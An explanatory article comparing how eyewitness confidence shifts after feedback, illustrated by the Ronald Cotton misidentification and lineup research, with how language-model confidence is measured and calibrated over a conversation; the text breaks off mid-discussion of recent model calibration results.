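# How Confidence Changes After the Fact in Eyewitnesses and in Conversational AI

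## Confidence, accuracy and what makes confidence informative

Confidence is a stated or measured degree of certainty that an answer or identification is correct. An eyewitness expresses it when she tells a detective how sure she is of a face, and a conversational AI system expresses it when it replies that it is 90% sure of a date. People use confidence as a guide to accuracy in both settings, but it can rise or fall after the answer, sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. Psychologists have studied this problem in witnesses since the 1970s, while research on language models is much more recent.

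The research on witnesses has had practical consequences because juries convict on confident testimony. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) cites 349 wrongful convictions that DNA testing had overturned since 1989. Mistaken eyewitness identification contributed to more than 70% of them.

### The identification of Ronald Cotton

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in North Carolina, and raped her. She studied his face during the attack so she could identify him later, and afterwards helped the police make a composite sketch. A restaurant manager who saw the sketch named one of his employees, Ronald Cotton. A few days after the attack, detectives laid six photographs in front of Thompson and told her the rapist might not be among them.

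She easily ruled out four of the men but hesitated over the other two, for nearly five minutes according to Wixted and Wells. Then she said, "I think this is the guy." In The American Prospect's account of what followed, one detective asked whether she thought that was the guy, and she answered, "It's him." Another asked whether she was sure, and she said, "Positive." When she asked how she had done, a detective told her she had done great. Her stated confidence had gone from tentative to complete after two questions that contained no information about the man in the photograph.

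Thompson later viewed seven men in person, and Cotton was the only one whose photograph she had already seen. She hesitated again, and according to The Appeal's *How Witness Identifications Send Innocent People to Prison*, she told the detective that Cotton looked the most like her attacker. He asked if she was certain, and she said yes. In *Eyewitness Accounts Still Prove Problematic in the Criminal Justice System* (Gavett, 2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett points out that nobody asked Thompson how certain she was: "she was, in effect, just asked to be certain." After she said yes, the detective told her she had picked the same man both times.

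By the trial in January 1985 Thompson had no doubt, and the jury convicted Cotton. The state supreme court ordered a new trial, and a second jury also convicted him. Thompson saw the real attacker, Bobby Poole, in the courtroom during that trial and did not recognise him. According to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*, DNA tests in 1995 excluded Cotton and matched Poole, who pleaded guilty to both of that night's rapes. Cotton had spent more than ten years in prison.

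Thompson's memory of her own certainty had changed too. In a newspaper article in 2000, she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs. The Appeal takes the hesitant dialogue from the memoir she wrote with Cotton about 25 years after the event. A confidence statement recorded in 1984, before the detectives' questions, would be better evidence than either recollection.

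### Malleability and justified change

Malleability is a change in confidence without new evidence about the answer to justify it. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, already treated it as one of three main themes in the scientific literature on lineups. The definition excludes justified changes, such as when someone who had been sure of Cotton's guilt gave up that belief because the laboratory found Poole's DNA.

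The detectives' remarks are a harder case. In Frontline's interview *Jennifer Thompson*, she recalled that after she chose the photograph, the police told her they had thought this might be the one, because Cotton had a prior conviction. A careful reasoner might then think Cotton slightly more likely to be guilty. But a jury needs a witness's confidence to reflect how well a face matches her memory, and Cotton's record has no bearing on that match. If the police's suspicions have already raised her confidence, a jury that also hears the grounds for those suspicions counts them twice. The news that she had picked the same man twice was even weaker evidence, since she had seen his photograph only days before the live lineup.

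Thompson did receive one piece of real evidence before the first trial. According to The American Prospect, she learned that the other victim had picked a filler, a man the police had recruited to stand in the lineup. This should have made her hesitate, but it strengthened her resolve.

The same distinction applies to conversations with AI systems. A user who answers a claim with a passage from a reliable encyclopaedia has given the system a reason to revise it, unlike a user who only writes "Are you sure?"

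Cotton's case resembles many other known errors. Garrett studied the trials of people whose convictions were later overturned by DNA evidence. In a passage that The American Prospect quotes, he reports that in 57% of the trials with eyewitness testimony, the witness had earlier been uncertain. Some of these witnesses had said they were unsure, and others had first picked a different person or nobody. Almost all of them were certain by the time they testified. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable or Is It* (2015) puts the number of misidentification cases in his analysis at 161. Because Garrett's cases are all mistakes, we can't use them to work out how many hesitant witnesses were right, or how often witnesses who were certain from the start were right. Measuring how well confidence predicts accuracy requires both right and wrong answers, with a level of confidence recorded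 for each.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If confidence is calibrated, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a paper on language models in conversation, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write this condition as P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of how high confidence is overall.

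The usual measure of calibration for language models is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The bins then count in proportion to their size:

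ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the number of answers in all.

An invented example shows that a person can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Ana and Ben each get 70 of 100 quiz questions right. Ana says "70% sure" every time. Ben says "95% sure" when his answer is right and "75% sure" when it is wrong.

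| | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Ben | 95% | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| Ben | 75% | 30 | 0 | 75 |

Ana's ECE is zero. Ben's is 0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 75, or 26 points, which is very bad. Yet Ana's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, while someone who has seen Ben's past record can catch every mistake by checking the answers he marks 75%. A past record lets a reader correct for poor calibration, but it can't show which of Ana's answers are more doubtful, because she expressed the same confidence in all of them.

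ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one bin held all of Ben's answers, his average confidence would be 89% and his accuracy 70%, so his ECE would fall to 19 points even though his answers hadn't changed.

The same problem exists in eyewitness research, which for years relied on the correlation between confidence and accuracy. According to Wixted and Wells, Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that this correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, depending on how witnesses' ratings are distributed across the confidence scale.

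Malleability can damage either calibration or discrimination. If praise added four points to each of Ben's confidence statements, it would change his calibration but not his discrimination. If praise made him 95% sure of his wrong answers as well as his right ones, his confidence would no longer discriminate between them.

### How a lineup works

In a lineup, police show a witness one person they suspect of the crime among fillers, who resemble the suspect but are known to be innocent. The usual recommendation is at least five fillers. The lineup may be live or use photographs. The witness can identify the suspect, identify a filler, or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not there.

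Fillers are a check on guessing. A witness who picks at random from six faces will choose the suspect one time in six. The other five times, the witness will choose a filler, which the police can immediately recognise as an error. Wixted and Wells compare a lineup made up only of suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. Thompson's photo array contained only suspects. Poole was missing from both the array and the live lineup, so the correct response each time was to choose nobody.

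Wells divided the factors that affect identification accuracy into two groups. The justice system can control system variables, such as lineup instructions, but not estimator variables, such as lighting at the crime.

In a real investigation, the police do not know whether their suspect is guilty, so nobody can check whether the witness's choice is correct. Researchers therefore stage a crime, live or on video, and show some witnesses a lineup that contains the culprit and others a lineup in which a similar-looking innocent person replaces him. If every lineup contained the culprit, every identification of the suspect would be correct, and the study could not measure how often witnesses identify innocent suspects.

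The American Prospect describes an experiment in which Wells showed 100 witnesses a lineup that included the culprit. Of these, 54 picked him, 21 thought he was absent and 25 picked someone else. When Wells removed the culprit and tested another 100 witnesses, only 32 chose nobody. Almost all the others picked the innocent person who looked most like the culprit. Wells concluded that witnesses often make a relative judgment, choosing the best match even when the culprit is absent.

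No one in a laboratory study is really under suspicion, so researchers need a rule for counting identifications of an "innocent suspect". Some choose one face in the culprit-absent lineup beforehand as the suspect. Others count all the choices from that lineup and divide by the number of faces, which assumes that the lineup was fair.

Wixted and Wells also distinguish calibration from suspect-ID accuracy, which is closer to what a jury has to judge. Calibration studies count the identification of a filler as an error, but courts never try fillers, because the police already know they are innocent. Suspect-ID accuracy is therefore the share of suspect identifications, at a given level of confidence, in which the suspect was guilty.

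### How researchers read confidence from a language model

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next token, a word or part of a word, is after a given stretch of text. It learns these probabilities from very large quantities of writing. To answer a question, it produces one token, adds it to the text and calculates again, until the reply is complete.

The model's context is the text it reads when it produces a reply, including the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues represent the context at a given turn as a list of all earlier user messages and replies, plus the newest user message. The model computes both its reply and its confidence in that reply from this list, so a user's objection changes the input to both, even if the objection contains no argument.

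Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. It is the closest counterpart to a witness's stated confidence, and the only measure an ordinary user is likely to see.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, which here is about 0.71. The measure's weakness is that it depends on wording. A model that splits its probability between "USA" and "United States" will show low confidence in each phrase even if it always names the same country.

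Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence without relying on how the model words it. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many replies agree in substance. If eight out of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. The confidence is 100% if the model makes the same mistake every time.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability that a model gives to its own answer being true. The researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability that the model gives to "True".

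These methods can give very different estimates of the same model's calibration. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on trivia questions. At the first turn of the conversation, its ECE was about 6 points with token probabilities, 20 with repeated sampling, 22 with verbalized confidence and 23 with P(True). For Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, repeated sampling gave the lowest ECE of the four methods, at 15 points, while verbalized confidence gave 44. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore means little unless one knows how its confidence was measured. The paper also calculates ECE separately for each turn, which shows how calibration changes over a conversation.

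### A worked example with base rates

How much a high-confidence identification should persuade a jury depends on how often witnesses identify guilty suspects with high confidence, how often they identify innocent suspects with high confidence, and the base rate, which is the share of suspects who are guilty.

In this invented example, 30% of witnesses who see a lineup containing the culprit identify him with high confidence. When the lineup contains an innocent suspect instead, 1% identify that suspect with high confidence. The police then praise the witnesses for their choices, and the two rates rise to 40% and 6% because some witnesses who had picked the suspect hesitantly are now sure. Nobody changes their choice. The table gives the results for 1,000 witnesses, each of whom sees one lineup.

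| Base rate and timing | Guilty suspects identified with high confidence | Innocent suspects identified with high confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half guilty, before feedback | 150 | 5 | 97% |
| Half guilty, after feedback | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| One in five guilty, before feedback | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| One in five guilty, after feedback | 80 | 48 | 63% |

Before feedback, a high-confidence identification is 30 times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when he is innocent, but after feedback it is less than seven times as likely. When one suspect in five is guilty, feedback adds 60 witnesses to the high-confidence group, 40 of whom identified an innocent person. A jury that hears only the later statements cannot tell these 60 from the 68 who were highly confident before feedback.

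Feedback does harm here because it raises confidence more in mistaken identifications than in accurate ones. If it had doubled both rates, to 60% and 2%, the share correct would not have changed. Praise has this harmful effect in the experiments that Wixted and Wells review.

Real base rates are hard to know. Wixted and Wells report an estimate of 35% for lineups in Houston, which comes from a statistical model and could be wrong. With the invented rates above, a base rate of 35% gives 94% correct before feedback and 78% after it. Wixted and Wells also cite Behrman and Richards, who reviewed the records of 306 lineups in Northern California and found that before the lineup, police had no evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%. A police department can raise its base rate by requiring some evidence before putting a suspect in a lineup, so Wixted and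 Wells count the base rate as a system variable.

For a language model, the corresponding base rate is the share of questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model expresses high confidence in 30% of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. On questions it gets right half the time, 97% of its high-confidence answers will be correct. On harder questions that it gets right 20% of the time, that figure falls to 88%. A developer who checks a model's confidence only on easy questions will therefore overestimate how accurate its high-confidence answers are on harder ones.

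## What a witness's first statement of confidence shows

By 2017 several American courts were telling jurors to give little weight to a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells agreed with this advice for confidence expressed in court, but argued that jurors should give more weight to the confidence a witness expresses at her first lineup if the police run it properly.

They claim that when a lineup meets five requirements, which they call pristine conditions, adult witnesses who identify the suspect with high confidence are almost always right. A confident first identification is therefore strong evidence only if the procedure was good. They also claim that witnesses with low confidence are wrong much more often, however the police ran the lineup, so a hesitant first identification is always a reason to doubt it.

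### The five conditions

The conditions come from the 1998 recommendations by Wells and colleagues:

1. The lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is a filler.
2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The witness hears beforehand that the offender may not be there.
4. The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect. Researchers call this a double-blind lineup.
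5. The officer asks the witness how confident she is as soon as she chooses, and records her answer.

All five are meant to leave the witness's memory as the only basis for her confidence. If the suspect is thin with a moustache and the fillers are stout and clean-shaven, a witness can pick him out from her own description without recognising his face. To check for this, researchers give the description to people who never saw the crime and ask them to find the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, these mock witnesses should succeed only about one time in six.

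Police can also make a lineup unfair by the way they find the suspect. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. Police had suspected him because he resembled a composite sketch the victim had helped make. Searching with a sketch or surveillance image tends to turn up people who look like the offender, so Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch or image.

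The caution that the offender may not be in the lineup can also fail. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that it had little effect on witnesses who had already heard suggestions that the offender would be there. These witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them. An officer who phones a witness and says "We got the guy" might make another officer's later caution ineffective. Wixted and Wells concede that nobody has a workable solution.

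### Why memory should produce informative confidence

Wixted and Wells explain the link between confidence and accuracy with signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Each face in a lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree. The offender's face usually produces a stronger match than an innocent person's, but the ranges of match strength overlap. The witness identifies someone if the match passes a threshold and reports high confidence only if it passes a higher one.

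In their illustration, witnesses identify 37% of guilty suspects with high confidence but 2% of innocent ones. They identify another 13% of guilty suspects and 9% of innocent ones with low confidence. If half the suspects are guilty, 95% of the high-confidence identifications are correct, compared with 59% of the low-confidence ones.

An unfair lineup disrupts this pattern because an innocent suspect who stands out can match the witness's memory strongly enough to pass her usual threshold for high confidence, even though the culprit is absent.

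### Why the link once looked weak

Early researchers summarised the link between confidence and accuracy with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Studies from the 1970s generally found correlations between 0 and 0.2. Those studies combined witnesses who chose someone with witnesses who chose nobody, whose confidence is less informative. In 1995, Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler analysed 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who chose someone. Wixted and Wells complain that later authors often cited this analysis as proof of a weak link, although its main finding was that the link was stronger than people had thought.

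Even a correlation well below 0.41 is compatible with perfect calibration. In that case the correlation equals the spread of the confidence ratings divided by the spread of accuracy, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0:

r = SD(confidence) / SD(accuracy)

Confidence can correlate weakly with accuracy even when each witness's rating equals the probability that she is right. Suppose 100 witnesses each choose someone, and 70 are right. Half say they are 60% sure and half say 80%, and each group is right exactly that often. With such perfect calibration, the correlation is the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of accuracy, which here is 0.10 divided by 0.46, or only 0.22. If half had said 40% and half 100%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation would have been 0.65.

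Jurors also need a different measure from the correlation: how accurate witnesses are at each level of confidence. They already know how confident the witness was and want to know how likely the witness is to be right. The correlation reflects how much more confident accurate witnesses are, on average, than inaccurate ones.

In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for one of the people witnesses had to identify and 0.36 for the other. But witnesses who were 0–20% confident were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 85% of the time. Choosing a filler counts as an error in these percentages. Suspect-ID accuracy leaves out filler choices, and researchers call a plot of it against confidence a confidence-accuracy characteristic.

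### The laboratory results

Wixted and Wells recalculated the accuracy of suspect identifications in experiments that tested adults with lineups designed to be fair and recorded their confidence within five minutes of the choice. Fifteen of the experiments used a confidence scale from 0 to 100.

| Stated confidence | Average suspect-ID accuracy | Range across the studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 63.7% | 37.5–83.3% |
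| 90–100% | 97.1% | 94.2–99.7% |

The culprit was usually in half of the lineups, so witnesses choosing at random would have scored about 50%. Even a low-confidence identification was therefore, on average, some evidence of guilt, though weak. But accuracy varied widely in the low-confidence group, so the average is a poor guide to any single set of conditions.

Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data for three of the experiments in the 1995 analysis, the kind of experiment that had helped persuade courts to disregard confidence. The average correlation in these three was 0.37, so confidence accounted for only 14% of the variation in accuracy. Yet the accuracy of suspect identifications rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest.

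Most of the studies did not report how often witnesses chose each face, so Wixted and Wells had to estimate how many would have identified an innocent suspect. They assumed that when the culprit was absent, witnesses spread their mistaken choices evenly over the lineup. If *o* is the odds of a correct choice in the original data and *n* is the number of faces, this gives:

suspect-ID accuracy = o / (o + 1/n)

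If 80% of confident choices from a six-person lineup are correct, the odds that a choice is correct are 4 to 1, and suspect-ID accuracy is 4 / (4 + 1/6), or 96%. But if the innocent suspect attracts half of the mistaken choices instead of a sixth, accuracy falls to 89%. The very high figures therefore depend on fair lineups. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that some lineups may have been unfair and rely on the average across many studies.

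High-confidence identifications were less accurate in experiments with deliberately unfair lineups. Wetmore and colleagues compared fair lineups with ones in which an innocent suspect stood out. Among witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating, identifications of the suspect were 100% accurate with the fair lineups and 80% accurate with the biased ones. In another experiment, by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, the innocent suspect's picture was a lightly altered photograph of the culprit, and high-confidence accuracy fell to about 70%.

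Colloff, Wade and Strange showed witnesses a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, identifications made with high confidence were about 66% accurate. When everyone in the lineup had it, or the researchers covered it up on every face, accuracy was about 86%, still well below the 95% or more that fair lineups usually produced. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the shortfall and took it to mean that researchers do not fully understand what determines high-confidence accuracy. They also knew of no detailed studies of how much this accuracy falls when the other conditions are not met, such as when a lineup is not double-blind.

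Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, commented that emphasizing pristine conditions could lead people to undervalue confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they argued that confidence can indicate accuracy even in imperfect lineups, and that knowing a witness's confidence may help a jury more than knowing whether the conditions were pristine. Results from one set of unfair lineups partly support them, because accuracy still rose strongly with confidence and reached 88% at the highest level of confidence. In an unfair lineup, a confident witness can be more likely to be right than a hesitant one and still be wrong too often to justify a conviction.

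### The police studies in Houston and Minnesota

Laboratory witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their choice. To test whether the results hold in real investigations, Wixted and four colleagues studied 348 photo lineups that the Houston Police Department's robbery division used in 2013. Each lineup had six faces, the suspect was a stranger to the witness, and the investigator did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses who chose someone rated their confidence as positive, strong tentative or weak tentative.

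Since nobody knew which suspects were guilty, the researchers worked from the choices of fillers, which are always errors because fillers are known to be innocent. Wixted and Wells report that high-confidence witnesses chose the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair lineup with five fillers, witnesses should mistakenly choose an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. The 17 filler choices therefore suggest about three high-confidence identifications of innocent suspects (17 / 5 ≈ 3), which would leave 69 of the 72 suspect identifications correct, or 96%. Using a signal detection model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated accuracy at about 97% for high-confidence identifications and about 50% for low-confidence ones.

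The calculation assumes that the lineups were fair. The researchers showed 30 randomly chosen lineups to 49 mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected if the lineups were fair. This suggests that the lineups were fair on average, but some may still have been unfair. Mock witnesses also have only a verbal description, so they could miss a resemblance it does not mention. If innocent suspects attracted three times as many confident choices as the average filler, about 10 of the 72 identifications would be wrong and accuracy would be 86%. In another part of the study, which used a different procedure to keep officers from influencing witnesses, the mock witnesses' choices showed that the lineups were unfair.

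In the other field study, Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri followed 206 witnesses in Hennepin County, Minnesota. They counted "jump-out" identifications, which the witness made quickly and with absolute certainty. Of the 26 in which the suspect was a stranger, 25 were of the suspect and one was of a filler. Random choices would have produced about four suspects and 22 fillers. Less confident witnesses chose the suspect about 60% of the time. Wixted and Wells knew of no other field studies that combined fair lineups, blind administration and confidence ratings. The two studies agree with the laboratory results, but their high-confidence figures come from only 97 identifications of suspects and 18 of fillers, and researchers could not check whether the identified suspects were guilty.

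### What exonerations can show

Known wrongful convictions are another source of evidence about first identifications. Of the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States, 190 involved a mistaken eyewitness, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of those. *Convicting with confidence* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with three psychologists, describes what the records contain.

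| What emerged at trial about the witness | Cases, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| Had first chosen a filler, another suspect or nobody | 64 |
| Had been unsure of the identification | 34 |
| Had said she never saw the culprit's face | 15 |
| At least one of these | 91 |

Some cases belong in more than one row, which is why the first three rows add up to 113 rather than 91.

Wixted reads these cases as evidence that first identifications are reliable. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, initial confidence was known in 92 of the 161 cases, and none of those witnesses had said they were confident. Berkowitz and colleagues give the number as 91. The larger difficulty with this reading is that these are the cases in which a problem with the witness's evidence came to light, and Garrett's definition of the group excluded confident first identifications.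 The trial records do not show whether the witnesses in the other 70 cases were confident or hesitant at first.

The records also don't show what most witnesses said at the first lineup. Only four of the 161 cases have a recording of the whole identification procedure. In the rest, the evidence is what witnesses recalled at trial, and a witness can forget her earlier doubts, as Jennifer Thompson did. Wixted and Wells wrote in 2017 that most of the misidentified exonerees were initially identified with low confidence. But in Garrett's count, only 34 witnesses, or 21%, recalled being unsure of their identification. The figure reaches 57% only if it also includes witnesses who had chosen someone else, chosen nobody or not seen the culprit's face.

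In 2025 Wixted published a larger analysis of more than 900 exonerations. According to BBC Science Focus, his team found reports of the first identification in 208 of them. In 190 of these cases the witness had rejected the lineup, chosen a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly. The other 18 witnesses, or 9%, were confident and wrong. Such errors do happen, then, although Wixted and colleagues claimed in 2018 that no witness in Garrett's cases was both mistaken and highly confident at first.

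The 9% is based on only the 208 cases with a report, less than a quarter of the total. It could be too low if the missing reports differ from the surviving ones. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that in the trials Garrett studied, glaring problems, such as a witness choosing a filler, may have come out because somebody had to explain them. A smooth first identification would have needed no explanation.

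Exonerations include only mistakes, so even a complete record of them would not show how often confident witnesses are right. Suppose 1,000 witnesses identify an innocent suspect, 90 of them confidently. If another 3,000 witnesses identify a guilty suspect and 60% of them are confident, 95% of all the confident identifications are correct. If only 300 witnesses identify a guilty suspect and 60% of them are confident, 67% are correct. The exonerations could look the same in both cases.

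They may also become less representative as lawyers learn about this research. Wixted told BBC Science Focus that he had counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped overturn the conviction. An innocent prisoner whom a witness confidently identified from the start has no such evidence.

### When the first lineup is not the first influence

The two sides disagree about how far to trust high confidence in a real case, but they agree on much else. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that low initial confidence can be a warning and that courtroom confidence is unreliable. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* reports that Garrett and Elizabeth Loftus, a founder of the study of how memories change, have also joined Wixted and Wells in a paper urging police to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once.

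Berkowitz and colleagues object to what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They cite a 2019 trial in New York at which Wixted testified that the witness's confidence on the first test was the most important factor. In their view, this message overlooks what may have happened before the test. They imagine a shop clerk who has been punched and later reads in a newspaper that police have arrested a man for punching a tourist. The clerk recognises the man in the photograph as his own attacker, and later picks him confidently from a lineup. This is the clerk's first lineup, but he has already seen the suspect's face in a report of a similar crime.

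Such encounters are hard to count, but witnesses often influence an investigation before any lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues report on 703 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations that involved mistaken eyewitnesses. In 321 cases, or 46%, the innocent person first became a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory. Some witnesses had given a description, and others had seen the person in the street and told the police. The registry figures do not measure how often such events made a witness more confident at the lineup.

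Wixted and Wells can reply that their claim covers only uncontaminated memory tests. This limit protects the claim as a statement about memory but makes it harder to use in court. A video of the lineup can show what the officer said and how long the witness hesitated, but not whether she had already seen the suspect's photograph online.

Confidence may also be less informative for some witnesses than for others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. The same research found that confidence predicted accuracy better when combined with the speed of the choice and the person's skill with faces than it did alone.

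Experts have nonetheless moved towards the view that initial confidence is useful. BBC Science Focus describes a survey in which 90% of memory experts agreed that an immediate confidence statement can provide information about accuracy if police follow best practice. This is a weaker claim than saying that highly confident witnesses are almost always right.

### Poor viewing conditions

Pristine conditions cover only what the police control. A witness may still have seen the culprit briefly, from far away or in bad light. Wixted and Wells proposed that a poor view need not make high confidence less trustworthy. A witness with a weak memory should seldom feel a strong match with any face, and so should seldom be highly confident. Poor views would then lead to fewer confident identifications, but these would be as accurate as confident ones made after a good view.

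Several of the experiments Wixted and Wells reviewed fit this prediction. Palmer and colleagues let witnesses see a person for either 5 or 90 seconds and tested them either immediately or a week later. Memory was worse after the shorter view and after the delay, but high-confidence identifications were equally accurate. Other researchers found the same with delays of up to nine months, when the culprit had a weapon, and when the witness and culprit were of different races. Wixted and Wells still considered the question unsettled. From one study of viewing distance, they estimated that high-confidence accuracy was below 90% at every distance and fell to about 70% at the longest distances. However, that study did not use lineups, and each participant made 16 decisions about faces.

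Researchers have since reported more exceptions. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) lists long viewing distances, slow decisions and several poor conditions at once, a combination Giacona and colleagues studied in 2021. The distances on that list begin at 12.5 metres, but one of the distance studies, by Nyman and colleagues, found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy held up to 40 metres in good light.

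Whether a result counts as an exception depends on the standard. Wixted and Wells called high-confidence identifications "remarkably accurate", which Moore and colleagues take to mean at least 95% correct. Winsor and colleagues found that confident children aged 7 to 9 were right 91% of the time, which fails that standard, although Winsor's team described the accuracy as high. A result of 91% weakens the general idea that high confidence indicates high accuracy much less than a result of 70% would, but it still means three times as many errors as a result of 97%.

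Moore and colleagues ran their own test with 842 children and 213 adults. Each participant watched a staged crime through a virtual reality headset and saw the culprit for 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was weak in every age group, even after the longer view. The researchers concluded that high confidence did not predict accuracy and that the pristine-conditions claim failed under both good and poor viewing conditions. But so few adults made high-confidence identifications that the researchers could not plot how confidence related to accuracy for them. Wixted and Wells made their claim only about adults, so the experiment is poor evidence against it. They also predicted roughly what happened here, that adults with weak memories would rarely express high confidence.

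Some studies find that poor viewing leaves high-confidence accuracy intact. The usual explanation is that witnesses raise their threshold for high confidence when their memory is weak. Stretch and Wixted proposed a rule of this kind in 1998. Moore and colleagues explain that both that paper and a 2018 study by Semmler and colleagues allow for people adjusting imperfectly. Moore and colleagues cite the 2018 study both as support for the finding about poor viewing and as an exception to it.

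A calculation shows why the adjustment must eventually fail. Researchers use d′ (d-prime) to measure how well memory separates guilty from innocent faces. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between how well guilty faces match the memory on average and how well innocent faces do. The calculation assumes that matches for guilty and innocent faces follow bell curves of equal width, that half the suspects are guilty, and that the threshold for high confidence is two standard deviations above the average innocent face. The table compares a strong memory with a weak one.

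| Memory | Guilty faces above the threshold | Innocent faces above the threshold | High-confidence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 96% |
| d′ = 0.5 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 75% |

To restore 95% accuracy with the weak memory, the witness would have to raise her threshold to about six standard deviations, which only about one guilty face in 50 million would pass. The exact number depends on the shape of the curves and would be less extreme if matches for guilty faces varied more widely. But when memory is this weak, witnesses must either express high confidence very rarely or be wrong more often when they do.

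The experiments fit this pattern. d′ was about 0.57 in Giacona's poor viewing condition and about 0.30 in the longest-distance condition of another study that found an exception. The lineups with the culprit's near-twin had a d′ of about 0.6 and a high-confidence accuracy of about 70%. A bad view and an unfair lineup can therefore reduce accuracy to a similar degree, because both make it hard to tell the culprit from an innocent suspect.

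Mickes and Wixted accepted in 2021 that the relationship between confidence and accuracy must break down at some low level of d′. Moore and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established that level for witnesses of different ages. A court can't measure d′ for a single witness, but it can find out how far away she stood and how long she looked. These facts therefore still matter when the view was very poor, even if she was confident from the start.

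### From the lineup to the trial

Even if 98% of high-confidence identifications are correct, the figure may be much lower among the defendants a jury sees. Most convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and guilty people are probably more willing than innocent people to plead guilty, which would leave a larger share of innocent people among the defendants who go to trial. Wixted and Wells call this the plea effect.

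In one example, witnesses make 10,000 high-confidence identifications, 9,800 of guilty suspects and 200 of innocent ones. If 97% of the guilty suspects plead guilty and everyone else goes to trial, juries will see 294 guilty defendants and 200 innocent ones. The error rate rises from 2% at the lineup to about 40% at trial, before the jury considers any other evidence.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the assumptions. If prosecutors are twice as likely to pursue a guilty suspect as an innocent one, because there is more likely to be other evidence against him, and a quarter of guilty suspects choose a trial, then 96% of the confident identifications that reach a jury are correct. Nobody knows the true figures. An expert who tells a jury that confident witnesses are wrong 2% of the time therefore can't conclude that the defendant has a 2% chance of being innocent.

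## What a language model's first statement of confidence shows

Changes in confidence do the most harm when the original confidence was informative. When a witness has just chosen from a fair lineup, her first statement of confidence is a useful guide to her accuracy, so praise that changes her confidence spoils good evidence. If a language model's stated confidence bears little relation to its accuracy from the start, less information is lost when a user's later objections change it.

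Early findings were mixed. According to *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that P(True) was fairly well calibrated in large models on many tasks. Confidence stated in words was often too high, but Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that better prompts could help, especially for models trained with human feedback. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Xiong and colleagues found at about the same time that stated confidence tended to improve as models became more capable.

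### Calibration in recent models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right.

The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers wrote a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from official US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence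 was about 80% and the real chance was 92%.

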